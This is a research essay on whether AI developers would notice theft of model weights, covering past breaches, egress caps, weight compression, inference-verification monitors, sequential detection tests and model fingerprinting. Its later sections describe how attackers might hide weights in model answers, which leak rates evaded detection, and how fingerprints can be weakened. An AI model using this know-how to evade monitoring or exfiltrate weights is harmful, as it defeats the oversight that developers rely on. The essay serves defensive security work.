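NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, discovered its intruders after investigators went to help an airline. A hacking group known as Chimera, which researchers link to China, was in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020. It stole chip designs and monitored employees' communications, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023). The group got in partly with passwords from earlier data leaks, and it changed the phone numbers linked to accounts to get around a second login check. A system that checks only passwords and codes cannot distinguish an intruder who has both from an employee.

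In September 2019, hackers got into the reservation systems of Transavia, a subsidiary of the airline KLM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. Experts at Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the attack, noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses, van Gerven writes in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*. NXP's discovery therefore depended on Transavia noticing its own intruder and on Fox-IT following evidence that led beyond its client.

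SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* says the theft would not have come to light without the attack on Transavia. No one can be sure of that, since NXP might have found the group another way a year later. But NXP had noticed nothing in two years, so it is fair to doubt that it was close to finding them.

Chimera also attacked seven Taiwanese chip companies, according to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*, which brings the known victims to nine. Each extra victim gives investigators another chance to find the whole campaign. Suppose that each had a 20% chance of noticing the group in a way that would expose it everywhere, and that these chances were independent. The probability that at least one of the nine would do so is

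1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87

A thief with a single target would face only a 20% risk of detection. Real victims share security products and blind spots, so their chances of detecting a theft are not independent, and each extra victim would add less to the thief's risk than if they were. Still, a group that used the same equipment against several AI developers would run a higher risk than one that used fresh equipment against a single developer.

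Even after the discovery, outsiders could learn little from the case. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported the details in November 2023, more than three years after NXP found the group. NXP had mentioned the breach in several annual reports and said it did not expect a material effect on its business. That may well be true, at least in the short run, because NXP could keep making and selling the same chips. Van Gerven notes that it remains unclear which designs and software the group took.

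### F5 and the missing explanation

F5, an American company, makes equipment and software that direct and protect internet traffic for 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. On 9 August 2025, it learned that hackers working for a state had gained access to the systems where it develops its main product, BIG-IP. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, describes this access as "long-term, persistent". The hackers had copied some of the source code and information about security flaws that F5 was still fixing. F5 did not disclose the breach until 15 October because the US Department of Justice had decided that a delay was warranted. The filing gives no starting date for the access and no account of how F5 discovered it.

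*Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (Claims Journal, 2025) cites anonymous people briefed by F5 who dated the break-in to late 2023, so the hackers went undetected for more than a year and a half. They had entered through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet against F5's own advice to customers. They used BRICKSTORM, the backdoor from the long-running campaign that Mandiant investigated.

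One of these people said that after moving to F5's virtual machines, the hackers did almost nothing for more than a year. The source described this as a known tactic for outlasting logs, which many companies delete after about a year. But F5 was still able to tell customers how the hackers had got in, so some evidence of the entry presumably survived.

The hackers do not seem to have revealed themselves by publishing what they stole. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), written by its head of security a week after the filing, reports no sign of the stolen information in public or on the dark web. F5 had also seen no evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaws.

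This makes F5 the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the argument that quiet thieves stay hidden, because its intruders were quiet and somebody still found them. How much the case weakens the argument depends on how they were found, which remains unexplained. If F5's own monitoring caught them, other companies could copy the method. If a government or a security company alerted F5 after finding the same group elsewhere, F5 was as dependent on outsiders as NXP had been.

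F5 changed its defenses afterwards. Its head of security called the old controls "uneven" and listed improvements to monitoring, equipment inventory and the installation of software updates. F5 also began running detection software on its own BIG-IP devices at the edge of its network. According to the argument, a developer that knows about a breach will make reforms of this kind.

### Soviet cables and the atomic bomb

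The most consequential theft predates computer networks. During the Second World War, spies inside the American and British atomic bomb projects passed designs to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, began in 1941 and continued from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, began in 1944. American security officers knew during the war that Soviet intelligence was interested in the project, but they did not know about either man's spying.

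The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using a design close to the American one. The test proved that Soviet scientists could build a bomb, but it was far from proof that they had help. A rival's sudden progress is weak evidence of theft when the rival has good scientists of its own.

The evidence against Fuchs came instead from Soviet telegrams. In 1943, American codebreakers had begun work on encrypted messages between Soviet offices abroad and Moscow, in a project later named Venona. Soviet clerks first turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a printed pad. This encryption is unbreakable if nobody uses a page of digits twice. But the makers of the pads had printed some pages in duplicate in 1942, so some pairs of messages had the same digits added to them. If m₁ and m₂ are two such messages in numerical form and k is the shared page,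 the encrypted versions are

c₁ = m₁ + k and c₂ = m₂ + k

Subtracting one ciphertext from another that used the same random digits cancels those digits, giving c₁ − c₂ = m₁ − m₂. A patient codebreaker can then separate the two coded messages by guessing common phrases. In December 1946, Meredith Gardner read part of a 1944 telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. By September 1949 the decrypts had led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed the following January.

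Discovery depended heavily on when a spy's handlers had written about him. By the NSA's count, codebreakers could eventually read about 49% of the messages that one Soviet intelligence service sent from New York to Moscow in 1944, but only 15% of those from 1943 and under 2% of those from 1942. A spy mentioned only in 1942 was likely to escape detection, however careless he had been, because the duplicate pages happened to help with so few of that year's messages.

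Venona exposed some spies who had gone unnoticed, but others left no useful trace in the decrypts. George Koval, who worked at plants that made materials for the bomb, left the United States in 1948, before the FBI began investigating him. The public learned of his spying in 2007, when Russia honored him after his death.

Identifying a spy did not always lead to a public case. The decrypts exposed Hall, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. Prosecutors could not use the telegrams without revealing that the United States had read them, so he went free. His name became public only in the mid-1990s, after the NSA began to release the decrypts. Similarly, a government today might not tell an AI developer about a theft if it learned of the theft from a source it wanted to protect.

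The Americans could decrypt the telegrams years later because they had kept copies they could not yet read. Moscow learned of the codebreaking in the late 1940s, but it could not take back messages already in American files. Companies that delete their logs after 90 days lose the chance to discover old thefts this way.

### How much depended on the thief

| Theft | What the thief copied | Access began | Owner learned of it | What revealed it | Would a quieter thief have been found? |
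|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Hacking tools, 180 GB to 34 TB | Spring 2016 | March 2017 | Publication by WikiLeaks | Perhaps not, by the task force's own account |
| Microsoft | A signing key | Unknown; email access from May 2023 or earlier | June 2023 | Visible use, noticed by a customer | Probably later, if he avoided customers who checked detailed logs |
| Starwood | Records of up to 383 million guests | July 2014 | September 2018 | A chance alert on tables with card data | Not by that alert, if he left the tables alone |
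| NXP | Chip designs and other intellectual property | Late 2017 | Early 2020 | Another victim's investigation | Probably not in 2020 |
| F5 | Source code and details of unfixed flaws | Late 2023, according to unnamed sources | August 2025 | Not public | Unknown; these intruders were already quiet |
| Atomic bomb | Designs and research | 1941 for Fuchs | 1949 for Fuchs | Intelligence on the thief, from decrypted cables | Only if readable cables pointed to him |

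The CIA, Microsoft and NXP learned of their losses because the thief, or someone he supplied, did more than copy and keep the material. WikiLeaks published the CIA's tools, the hackers used Microsoft's key on Microsoft's servers, and Chimera left evidence that an investigation at an airline found. Someone who copied model weights once, from one developer, and ran them in private would not be exposed in any of these ways.

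An alert like Starwood's is more promising, because it can detect a theft in progress and the owner decides where to put it. Starwood's tool covered tables that card thieves were likely to want. An AI developer can choose what to watch more easily because it knows exactly which files hold the weights, but its own engineers and servers open those files constantly. Intelligence about the thief can reveal a theft long after the copying, but a developer relies on governments for most of it.

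### Why the list cannot give a rate

Like dwell-time data, the table includes only thefts that someone eventually found. The cases therefore show that thefts can stay hidden for years, but not how often they do. The table also doesn't show how common late discovery is among discovered thefts, because it leaves out the many intrusions that victims caught within days.

The list of known cases also leaves out thefts that were discovered but never made public. The details of the NXP case are public because a newspaper investigated it. F5's shares fell by more than 10% the day after its filing, which gives other companies a reason to disclose as little as the law allows.

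The selection also distorts the apparent causes of discovery. Suppose 100 thieves copy valuable files. Ten publish what they took, and the owners all find out. The other 90 keep their copies private, and owners discover nine of these thefts. A researcher who collected all 19 known cases might conclude that thieves usually give themselves away, because publication revealed more than half of those cases, even though only ten of the 100 thieves published anything.

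If owners discovered only one of the 90 private thefts, the researcher would have 11 cases, ten of them revealed by publication. Published thefts make up a larger share of known cases when owners are worse at detecting private ones.

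## Would an AI developer notice its model weights leaving?

The best objection to the claim that thieves can copy model weights undetected is that the files are too large to leave a network unnoticed. If that is right, the developer will learn of the theft, perhaps while it is still happening.

Copying the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second. A thief who wants to be less conspicuous has to copy it more slowly. At 10 gigabytes a day the copy takes 200 days, and at 1 gigabyte a day it takes 5.5 years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

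The exit time matters because a developer can still stop a theft that is in progress. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, espionage went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. A 4.4-hour copy would finish long before a typical victim noticed. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief discovered on day 122 would have only 1.2 of the 2 terabytes, and part of a model is probably worth far less than the whole.

So the large size of model weights helps a good deal against a slow thief, but it helps against a fast one only if the developer measures its outgoing traffic and reacts within hours. A large theft doesn't automatically raise an alarm. The CIA, for example, did not notice the loss of at least 180 gigabytes.

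### Metering and capping the traffic

Data leaving a network is called egress. A developer can meter it, recording how much each machine sends and where, so that a program can raise an alarm when the volume is unusual. This helps only if someone responds in time. The developer can also cap the rate of egress, which slows a thief even if nobody is watching. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states, therefore calls for caps built into hardware, where they would work "even if attempts go undetected."

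A cap on outgoing data relies on a model's weights being much larger than its answers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that an average chatbot user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A group of servers with 30,000 such users would send out less than 1 gigabyte a day. If the cap were 1 gigabyte a day, customers would still get their answers, but a thief would need 5.5 years to copy out the weights.

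Across a service with 100 million users, the same estimate gives 3 terabytes of text a day, which is more than the entire model. A thief could not use all of that traffic, because most of it goes to real customers, but a cap on the total would offer little protection. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their caps are designed for models much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where this isn't the case.

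Stolen weights are harder to notice among outgoing data when users receive images and audio as well as text. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who also receives one image and half an hour of speech a day gets about 1,000 times as much data as one who only reads text. They suggest physically separating the servers that hold a language model from those that assemble the final output, so that the servers with the weights need only enough bandwidth for text.

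Compressing answers before they cross the boundary would allow a tighter cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model restate its answers briefly, then encoded them using a language model's predictions, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. If this cut a service's traffic from 10 gigabytes a day to 0.3, and the cap were lowered to match, a theft under the cap would take about 18 years instead of 200 days. However, the customer would get a reworded answer, and compression that preserves every word saves less.

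The same researchers tried a more extreme version, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and receives only the answers, which amount to ten bits. The small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and a larger model could solve, depending on the test. But it did almost as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, which means that much of the gain came from trying again and that ten bits can't yet replace the large model's full answer.

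*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), describes a heated debate among the specialists consulted for it about whether caps on output are practical. Some thought caps would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work. Others expected them to severely harm legitimate work and provide little protection. The specialists may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different systems, since a cap suits a research cluster that sends out very little data much better than a popular service that streams video.

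At least one developer, Anthropic, says it has begun to use such limits. In May 2025 it announced that it had "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. When unusual bandwidth suggests that weights may be leaving, its security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected, which implies that they weren't that low yet. The announcement gives no figures. Anthropic says that setting the limits also forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its detection and response.

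### How compression shortens the exit

Thieves can compress data too. Brown and colleagues estimate that an attacker could make a model's weights 16 to 100 times smaller, which would reduce the exit time from months to days. For the 2-terabyte model, the times would be:

| Rate of copying | Full size | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
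| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years | 125 days | 20 days |

A shorter exit gives the developer fewer chances to notice. Suppose that the developer has the same chance p of noticing the theft on each day that it continues, and that the theft takes T days. The detection probability d, meaning the chance that the developer notices before the copy is complete, is

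d = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If the developer has a 1% chance of noticing a theft each day, it would notice a 200-day theft 87% of the time but a 12.5-day theft only 12% of the time. Both thieves send 10 gigabytes a day, so neither is more conspicuous on any given day. Brown and colleagues use the same formula with a more pessimistic 0.1% per day, which gives 18% for the longer theft and 1% for the shorter one. Both daily chances are assumptions, and nobody has measured the true one at an AI developer.

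The evidence for the strongest compression is thin. Brown and colleagues ran full tests only on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The smaller one lost less than two points on a standard knowledge test at about fourteenfold compression. The larger one, which they spent less effort restoring, dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about tenfold. They found signs that even bigger models compress better, but did not fully test any. Still, a developer that sets its cap assuming a thief must move all 2 terabytes may have much less time than it thinks.

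### Exits that the meter does not cover

The 2 terabytes also fit on a disk drive, which someone could carry out of the building without using the metered connection. Nevo and colleagues recommend regular searches for unauthorized devices and, at their highest level of security, supervised access for everyone. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to be present in the most sensitive areas.

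Strict caps create a physical risk. Developers sometimes have good reasons to move a whole model between sites, and Thiergart and colleagues' rules would require them to use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the cap. Complete copies of the weights would then leave the building as part of normal work. Someone who stole a drive would also need the key to read the weights.

An insider stealing weights may not need to break any rule until the last step. Some employees work with the weights every day, and their log entries look like ordinary work, much like those of the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's data. The experts Nevo and colleagues consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. For an average technology company with only basic security, their report estimates a 60% to 80% chance that a capable criminal group could use bribery to make progress toward stealing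 weights. This estimate is an expert judgment, since nobody has a count of such attempts.

When fewer people have access, each person's activity is easier to review. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Anthropic requires a second person to authorize access to its weights, so an insider acting alone would have to deceive a colleague or find a way around the system. It also listed sophisticated insiders among the threats it still needed to defend against better.

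Developers may also keep copies of their weights with cloud providers and other partners. Nevo and colleagues consider cases in which a separate organization runs the model on its own premises. The developer's own monitoring doesn't cover traffic leaving those premises, so it depends on the partner to watch the traffic and report anything unusual. Like the Microsoft customers who lacked the premium logs, the developer could be unable to see the evidence of a theft.

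A thief can choose which copy of the weights to steal and will presumably pick the least monitored one. Good monitoring at nine sites therefore does little to prevent theft if a tenth is poorly monitored. This is one reason Nevo and colleagues urge developers to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that size does not protect a developer's know-how, because some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

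### Replaying the model's answers

Even a service with a tight cap has to send answers to its customers. An intruder who controls the server could alter those answers slightly so that they carry pieces of the weights, and a person reading them might not notice anything strange.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking the answers by producing them again. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one with the help of random numbers. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same model with the same request and the same seed should make nearly the same choices. The check, known as inference verification, has four steps:

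1. A trusted system records each request, its answer and the seed.
2. A separate, trusted server selects some of these records at random.
3. The trusted server runs the same model on them with the recorded seeds.
4. It compares the tokens and flags any that normal variation is unlikely to explain.

Some variation remains because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change with the load on the server. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in rounding can change which one the model picks. In the researchers' experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions.

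The check limits how much data a thief can send without being flagged, even if it never catches one. If it accepts only one token at some position, the thief can't send any data there undetected. If it accepts two, the choice between them can carry one bit, and in general a choice among n accepted tokens can carry at most log₂ n bits. Adding this up over all positions gives an upper limit on how much data the answer can hide.

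For example, suppose the check accepts two tokens at 2 of 100 positions and one at the others. Those 100 tokens can carry at most 2 bits. Without a check, a thief could choose freely among perhaps 100,000 tokens at each position, which would allow about 1,660 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four publicly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, it limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In the paper's example, getting a 1-terabyte model out would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

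The 200-day minimum is not guaranteed. If the thief could first make the weights 16 times smaller, it would fall to about 13 days. But the ceiling assumes that the thief makes perfect use of every acceptable token, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real thieves to do much worse.

The trusted server needs less computing power than the original one because it already has the whole answer and can check all the positions in one pass instead of writing the answer token by token. The researchers estimate that this makes it three to five times as efficient for short texts, and more for long ones. It also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers have been altered, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. A busy service sends far more answers than that every day.

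The method works only if the intruder does not control the check. The records must be complete, because unrecorded answers are never examined. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the server will select, or influence the random numbers. The trusted server must run its code correctly and must not become another route for stealing the weights. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude from their analysis thieves who upload the weights through an employee's laptop, steal the hardware, or send information through the timing of messages. They describe the method as one part of a larger defense.

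The paper thanks a colleague for practical insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings" but doesn't say whose settings these were. Keri Warr of Anthropic is a co-author, so at least one developer has taken an interest in the scheme, but this isn't evidence that any developer relies on it.

### Adding up weak evidence

An alarm with a low false-alarm rate can still become useless if it checks enough tokens. Rinberg and colleagues report a rate below 1% in their paper's summary and 0.01% in its list of results. Even at 0.01%, if that rate applies to each token, 70,000 untampered tokens would set off seven false alarms on average. A developer could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but a patient thief might then avoid setting it off by altering each answer only slightly.

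Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) address this in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* by combining evidence from many answers. They first replay answers from a server known to be honest, to learn how often harmless differences occur. They look for differences at positions where the leading tokens were not close to a tie, because rounding is less likely to cause those. Counting every answer with a difference would not work, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model.

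In a simplified version of the test, suppose that 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious difference. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 2.8 after an answer with a suspicious difference and by 0.8 after an answer without one. On an honest server, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long the game goes on. So if the monitor raises the alarm at a score of 200, an honest server has at most a 0.5% chance of ever setting it off.

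Now suppose that an intruder's changes raise the share of suspicious answers from 10% to 30%. Ten typical answers then include three suspicious ones, and the score grows by a factor of

2.8³ × 0.8⁷ ≈ 4.6

The score is about 98 after 30 answers and about 450 after 40, so the alarm goes off somewhere in between. No single answer would have been convincing, since one in ten answers from an honest server looks just as suspicious. Ten typical answers from an honest server would shrink the score to about 0.4.

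The real test averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious, and adjusts the multipliers according to earlier answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they underestimated the honest rates. The total chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, as long as conditions during monitoring match those under which they measured the honest rates.

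They tried the test on four models against two kinds of attacker. Only the second could see the random numbers that determine the expected tokens, which let it choose changes that looked more like harmless differences. This attacker leaked information at three rates, from about 0.007 to 0.047 bits per token. Each trial lasted 250 answers.

| Model | Attacker without the random numbers: median answers until alarm | Attacker with them: caught at the lowest rate | At the middle rate | At the highest rate |
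|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test caught the less informed attacker in every trial and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, the researchers turned Rinberg and colleagues' token check into an alarm that went off at the first token the check classed as dangerous. This version raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest trials and missed the less informed attacker every time. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their check this way and had left open how to combine the evidence.

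Results against the better-informed attacker depended heavily on the model. The attacker could hide more easily with OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which produced more harmless differences. Both activate only some of their parts for each token, which may amplify rounding errors, but four models are too few to establish that as the cause. Watching for longer would not necessarily help, because the score doesn't tend to grow unless suspicious answers exceed the limit set for honest ones. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set those limits from only 125 answers per model, and more data would allow tighter ones.

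The attacks that went undetected leaked data slowly. The highest rate that escaped notice on Qwen3-30B-A3B was about 0.03 bits per token, and at that rate stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about 530 trillion tokens. If a service generated a trillion tokens a day and the thief controlled all of them, the theft would take about a year and a half, or about a month if the thief could make the weights 16 times smaller. At the same rate, the thief could steal a password or a signing key almost at once.

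The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the trials reused the same 250 honest answers for each model in different combinations, so they don't show how the test would perform over months of changing traffic. If customers begin to ask different kinds of questions, or the developer updates its software, the developer may have to measure the honest rates again. It must also be sure that no one is altering the server's answers when it does, or the test would treat the altered answers as normal. This is a real concern because spies can stay hidden for months.

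### How well protected are developers?

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop. They drew on expert advice to suggest measures for each level, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that bear on noticing or slowing a theft |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs |
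| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Logs of all sensitive use; tracking of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automatic detection of unusual activity; an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Output limits enforced by hardware; staged attempts to remove the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

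The levels are estimates, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state. The report did not rate individual developers. It found that leading developers had not fully adopted several urgent measures, such as keeping the weights on a few monitored systems and running insider-threat programs, although most of its urgent recommendations were feasible within about a year. It called SL5 "currently not possible" and estimated that the necessary defenses might take five years to develop.

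Nevo and colleagues also warn that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery. They cite a study of previously unknown software flaws, which is weaker support than a record of intrusions would be. Mandiant's median time to discovery for espionage is shorter but leaves out intrusions that have not been discovered, so neither source can show how long a state could stay inside an AI developer's network.

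By May 2025, Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls protecting its weights, primarily meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. That goal is closest to SL3. Anthropic's policy at the time also required it to be highly protected against non-state attackers who tried to steal weights. This is the company's own account, and it does not give the probability that Anthropic would detect a theft.

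The draft standard from March 2026 shows how much work remained at the top level, SL5. Members of a nonprofit task force wrote it with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The plan puts the most valuable models on a network with no outside connections, mainly for a developer's own automated research. Because that network would serve no customers, the developer could set much tighter caps than a public chatbot allows.

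Thiergart and colleagues leave several problems with stopping a state unsolved. The commercial AI chips they reviewed don't meet all the requirements they set, and they are unsure whether any long-distance connection between sites can be made safe from a state. They also doubt whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. A state is the kind of thief most likely to keep a stolen model private, and Anthropic's 2025 controls were not primarily designed to stop one.

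## What could reveal a missed theft afterwards?

A developer whose alarms miss a theft may still learn of it later, depending on what the thief does with the copy. The developer is most likely to find out if someone posts the weights online.

### Copies that became public

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and began sending the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files had already spread too widely to recall.

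The French developer Mistral had a similar leak. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model named "Miqu" on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral offered only as a paid service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. He added that the leaked copy was watermarked, meaning Mistral had hidden an identifying mark in it. If each customer's copy had a different mark, Mistral could have traced the leak easily.

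Neither developer had to search for its model, because strangers found it and talked about it. But publication shows only that someone has a copy, not when they made it. Mensch said Mistral had finished the main training of the leaked model in late September 2023, so the employee could have had the weights for up to four months. Mistral would probably never have known if he had kept them on a disk at home.

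Both developers had also given the weights to outsiders, so these leaks provide little evidence about whether a developer would notice an intruder copying weights from its own network.

### Selling access or staying quiet

A thief can also expose a stolen model by selling access to it. The thief has no training costs to recover but still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run the model. Banerjee doubts that a state could match the original developer on price, but makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale. Even then, Banerjee expects the developer to release its best model and win on price.

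This argument is weaker when the thief and the developer don't compete for the same customers. A company could sell access in a country that the developer doesn't serve, or present the model as its own work. *FNF* (2026), a paper on recognizing copied models, reports that some companies have copied openly published weights, made superficial changes, and claimed to have trained the model from scratch.

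Open use could also expose the theft and prompt the developer to tighten its security. How much that matters to the thief depends on how much the developer would improve. Suppose that a thief plans to steal one new model a year for four more years. Each attempt succeeds with probability q if the developer doesn't know about the first theft, and with the lower probability r if it does. Secrecy then gains the thief, on average,

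4 × (q − r) models

If exposure would cut the chance of success from 50% to 10%, secrecy is worth 1.6 models, and the thief should sell openly only if the sales would earn more than that. If exposure would cut it only to 40%, secrecy is worth 0.4 models. A thief therefore has less reason to hide the theft from a developer that is slow to improve its security.

Some of the most valuable uses of stolen weights don't require selling access. Banerjee imagines a developer with an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could speed up its own research, and outsiders would see only that the state's AI was improving. Surveillance and weapons development wouldn't require public access either. The thief might also sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, although Banerjee doubts that they would be worth so much.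 Each sale would increase the number of parties that could leak the secret.

### Testing whether a suspect is a copy

A developer that finds a suspicious model has to establish whether it was derived from one of the developer's own. Comparing the files may not be enough, because a thief can train the model further, compress it or merge it with another. The developer needs a fingerprint, a measurable property that survives such changes.

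If the developer can get the suspected copy's weights, it can run both models on the same inputs and compare their internal activity, the numbers each model calculates on the way to an answer. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method called REEF that compares how similarly each model represents different inputs. If the original represents two sentences almost identically and a third very differently, a model derived from it should tend to do the same. The method in *FNF* looks for consistent patterns in the models' activity, and its developers say it can recognize a copy even after someone has changed the model's architecture.

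*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. The owner records the model's internal activity on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, and averages each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a list of numbers called a refusal vector:

v = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

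The owner calculates v₁ for its own model and v₂ for the suspect, then measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

A similarity score near 1 suggests that two models share an origin, while unrelated models should score much lower. In a test with 76 models derived from known originals, the method identified the originals with high accuracy. Similarity stayed high after further training, compression and merging, but attacks that break a model's safety training could weaken the fingerprint. This is a serious limitation because a thief who wants the model for harmful purposes has good reason to remove its refusals, and could damage the fingerprint without meaning to.

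When a suspect model is available only as a paid service, the developer can ask it questions but can't inspect its weights. The developer can prepare for this by planting secret knowledge in its own model, like the passphrase that Banerjee suggests. *KinGuard* (2026) plants a set of related texts about a family instead of a single phrase. The owner prompts the suspect model with the beginning of one text and checks whether it continues as the original would. In tests on Meta's Llama 2, the success rate after further training was 69%, 98% or 100%, depending on the training data. Two simpler kinds of planted text reached at most 60%.

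A test must also avoid accusing unrelated models. Imagine that a developer plants ten secret questions, and that an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the planted answer to each. Further training by the thief leaves each planted answer intact with some probability, independently of the others. The developer has to decide how many correct answers count as a match:

| Correct answers required | Chance of matching an unrelated model | Chance of recognizing a copy if 60% of answers survive | Chance if 30% survive |
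|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1 in 9,000 | 99% | 62% |
| 5 of 10 | 1 in 40 million | 83% | 15% |

Requiring three matching answers would work well for a single suspect model, but would produce about 110 false matches among a million unrelated models. Requiring five would almost eliminate false matches but miss most copies that had been heavily retrained. Each time the owner tests someone else's service, it also reveals some of its secret questions, which the operator can record and block.

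Similar answers alone are weak evidence of theft because a rival can imitate a model without copying its weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and the result may sound like the original. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Planted answers help distinguish theft from distillation, since a rival is unlikely to collect an answer to a question it doesn't know to ask.

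A fingerprint can also mislead when models share an ancestor. Mistral had built the leaked Miqu model by training Llama 2 further, so a fingerprint inherited from Llama 2 would also have matched many models unrelated to Mistral. To distinguish its model from these, the owner needs a mark that it added itself.

None of these tests works on a model that the owner can't reach. Suppose that a stolen copy has a 5% chance of ever becoming accessible, that the owner then has a 50% chance of testing it, and that the test recognizes a copy 90% of the time. The owner would discover

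0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.25%

of such thefts. A perfect test would raise this only to 2.5%, while doubling the chance of access would raise it to 4.5%. These numbers are invented, but if thieves mostly keep their copies private, better fingerprints will reveal few additional thefts. Their main use is to settle what a suspect model is once somebody has found it.

### The engineer who pitched to investors

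An investigation can also uncover a theft even if the stolen material never surfaces. This happened at Google with Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on the systems that run the company's AI data centers. He took documents about chips and software, not model weights, but the case is unusually well documented.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding took more than 1,000 files from Google between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged employees' file transfers and monitored data that left its network, but this method helped him evade immediate detection.

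Within a month of the first upload, a Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in Shanghai, which planned to build software for training large AI models. He didn't tell Google about the offer or his company. In November 2023, he pitched his company to investors in Beijing. One of the company's documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

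On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. These were the first uploads Google noticed, and an investigator had questioned him by 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all the copies. He didn't mention the earlier files, which Google did not yet know about.

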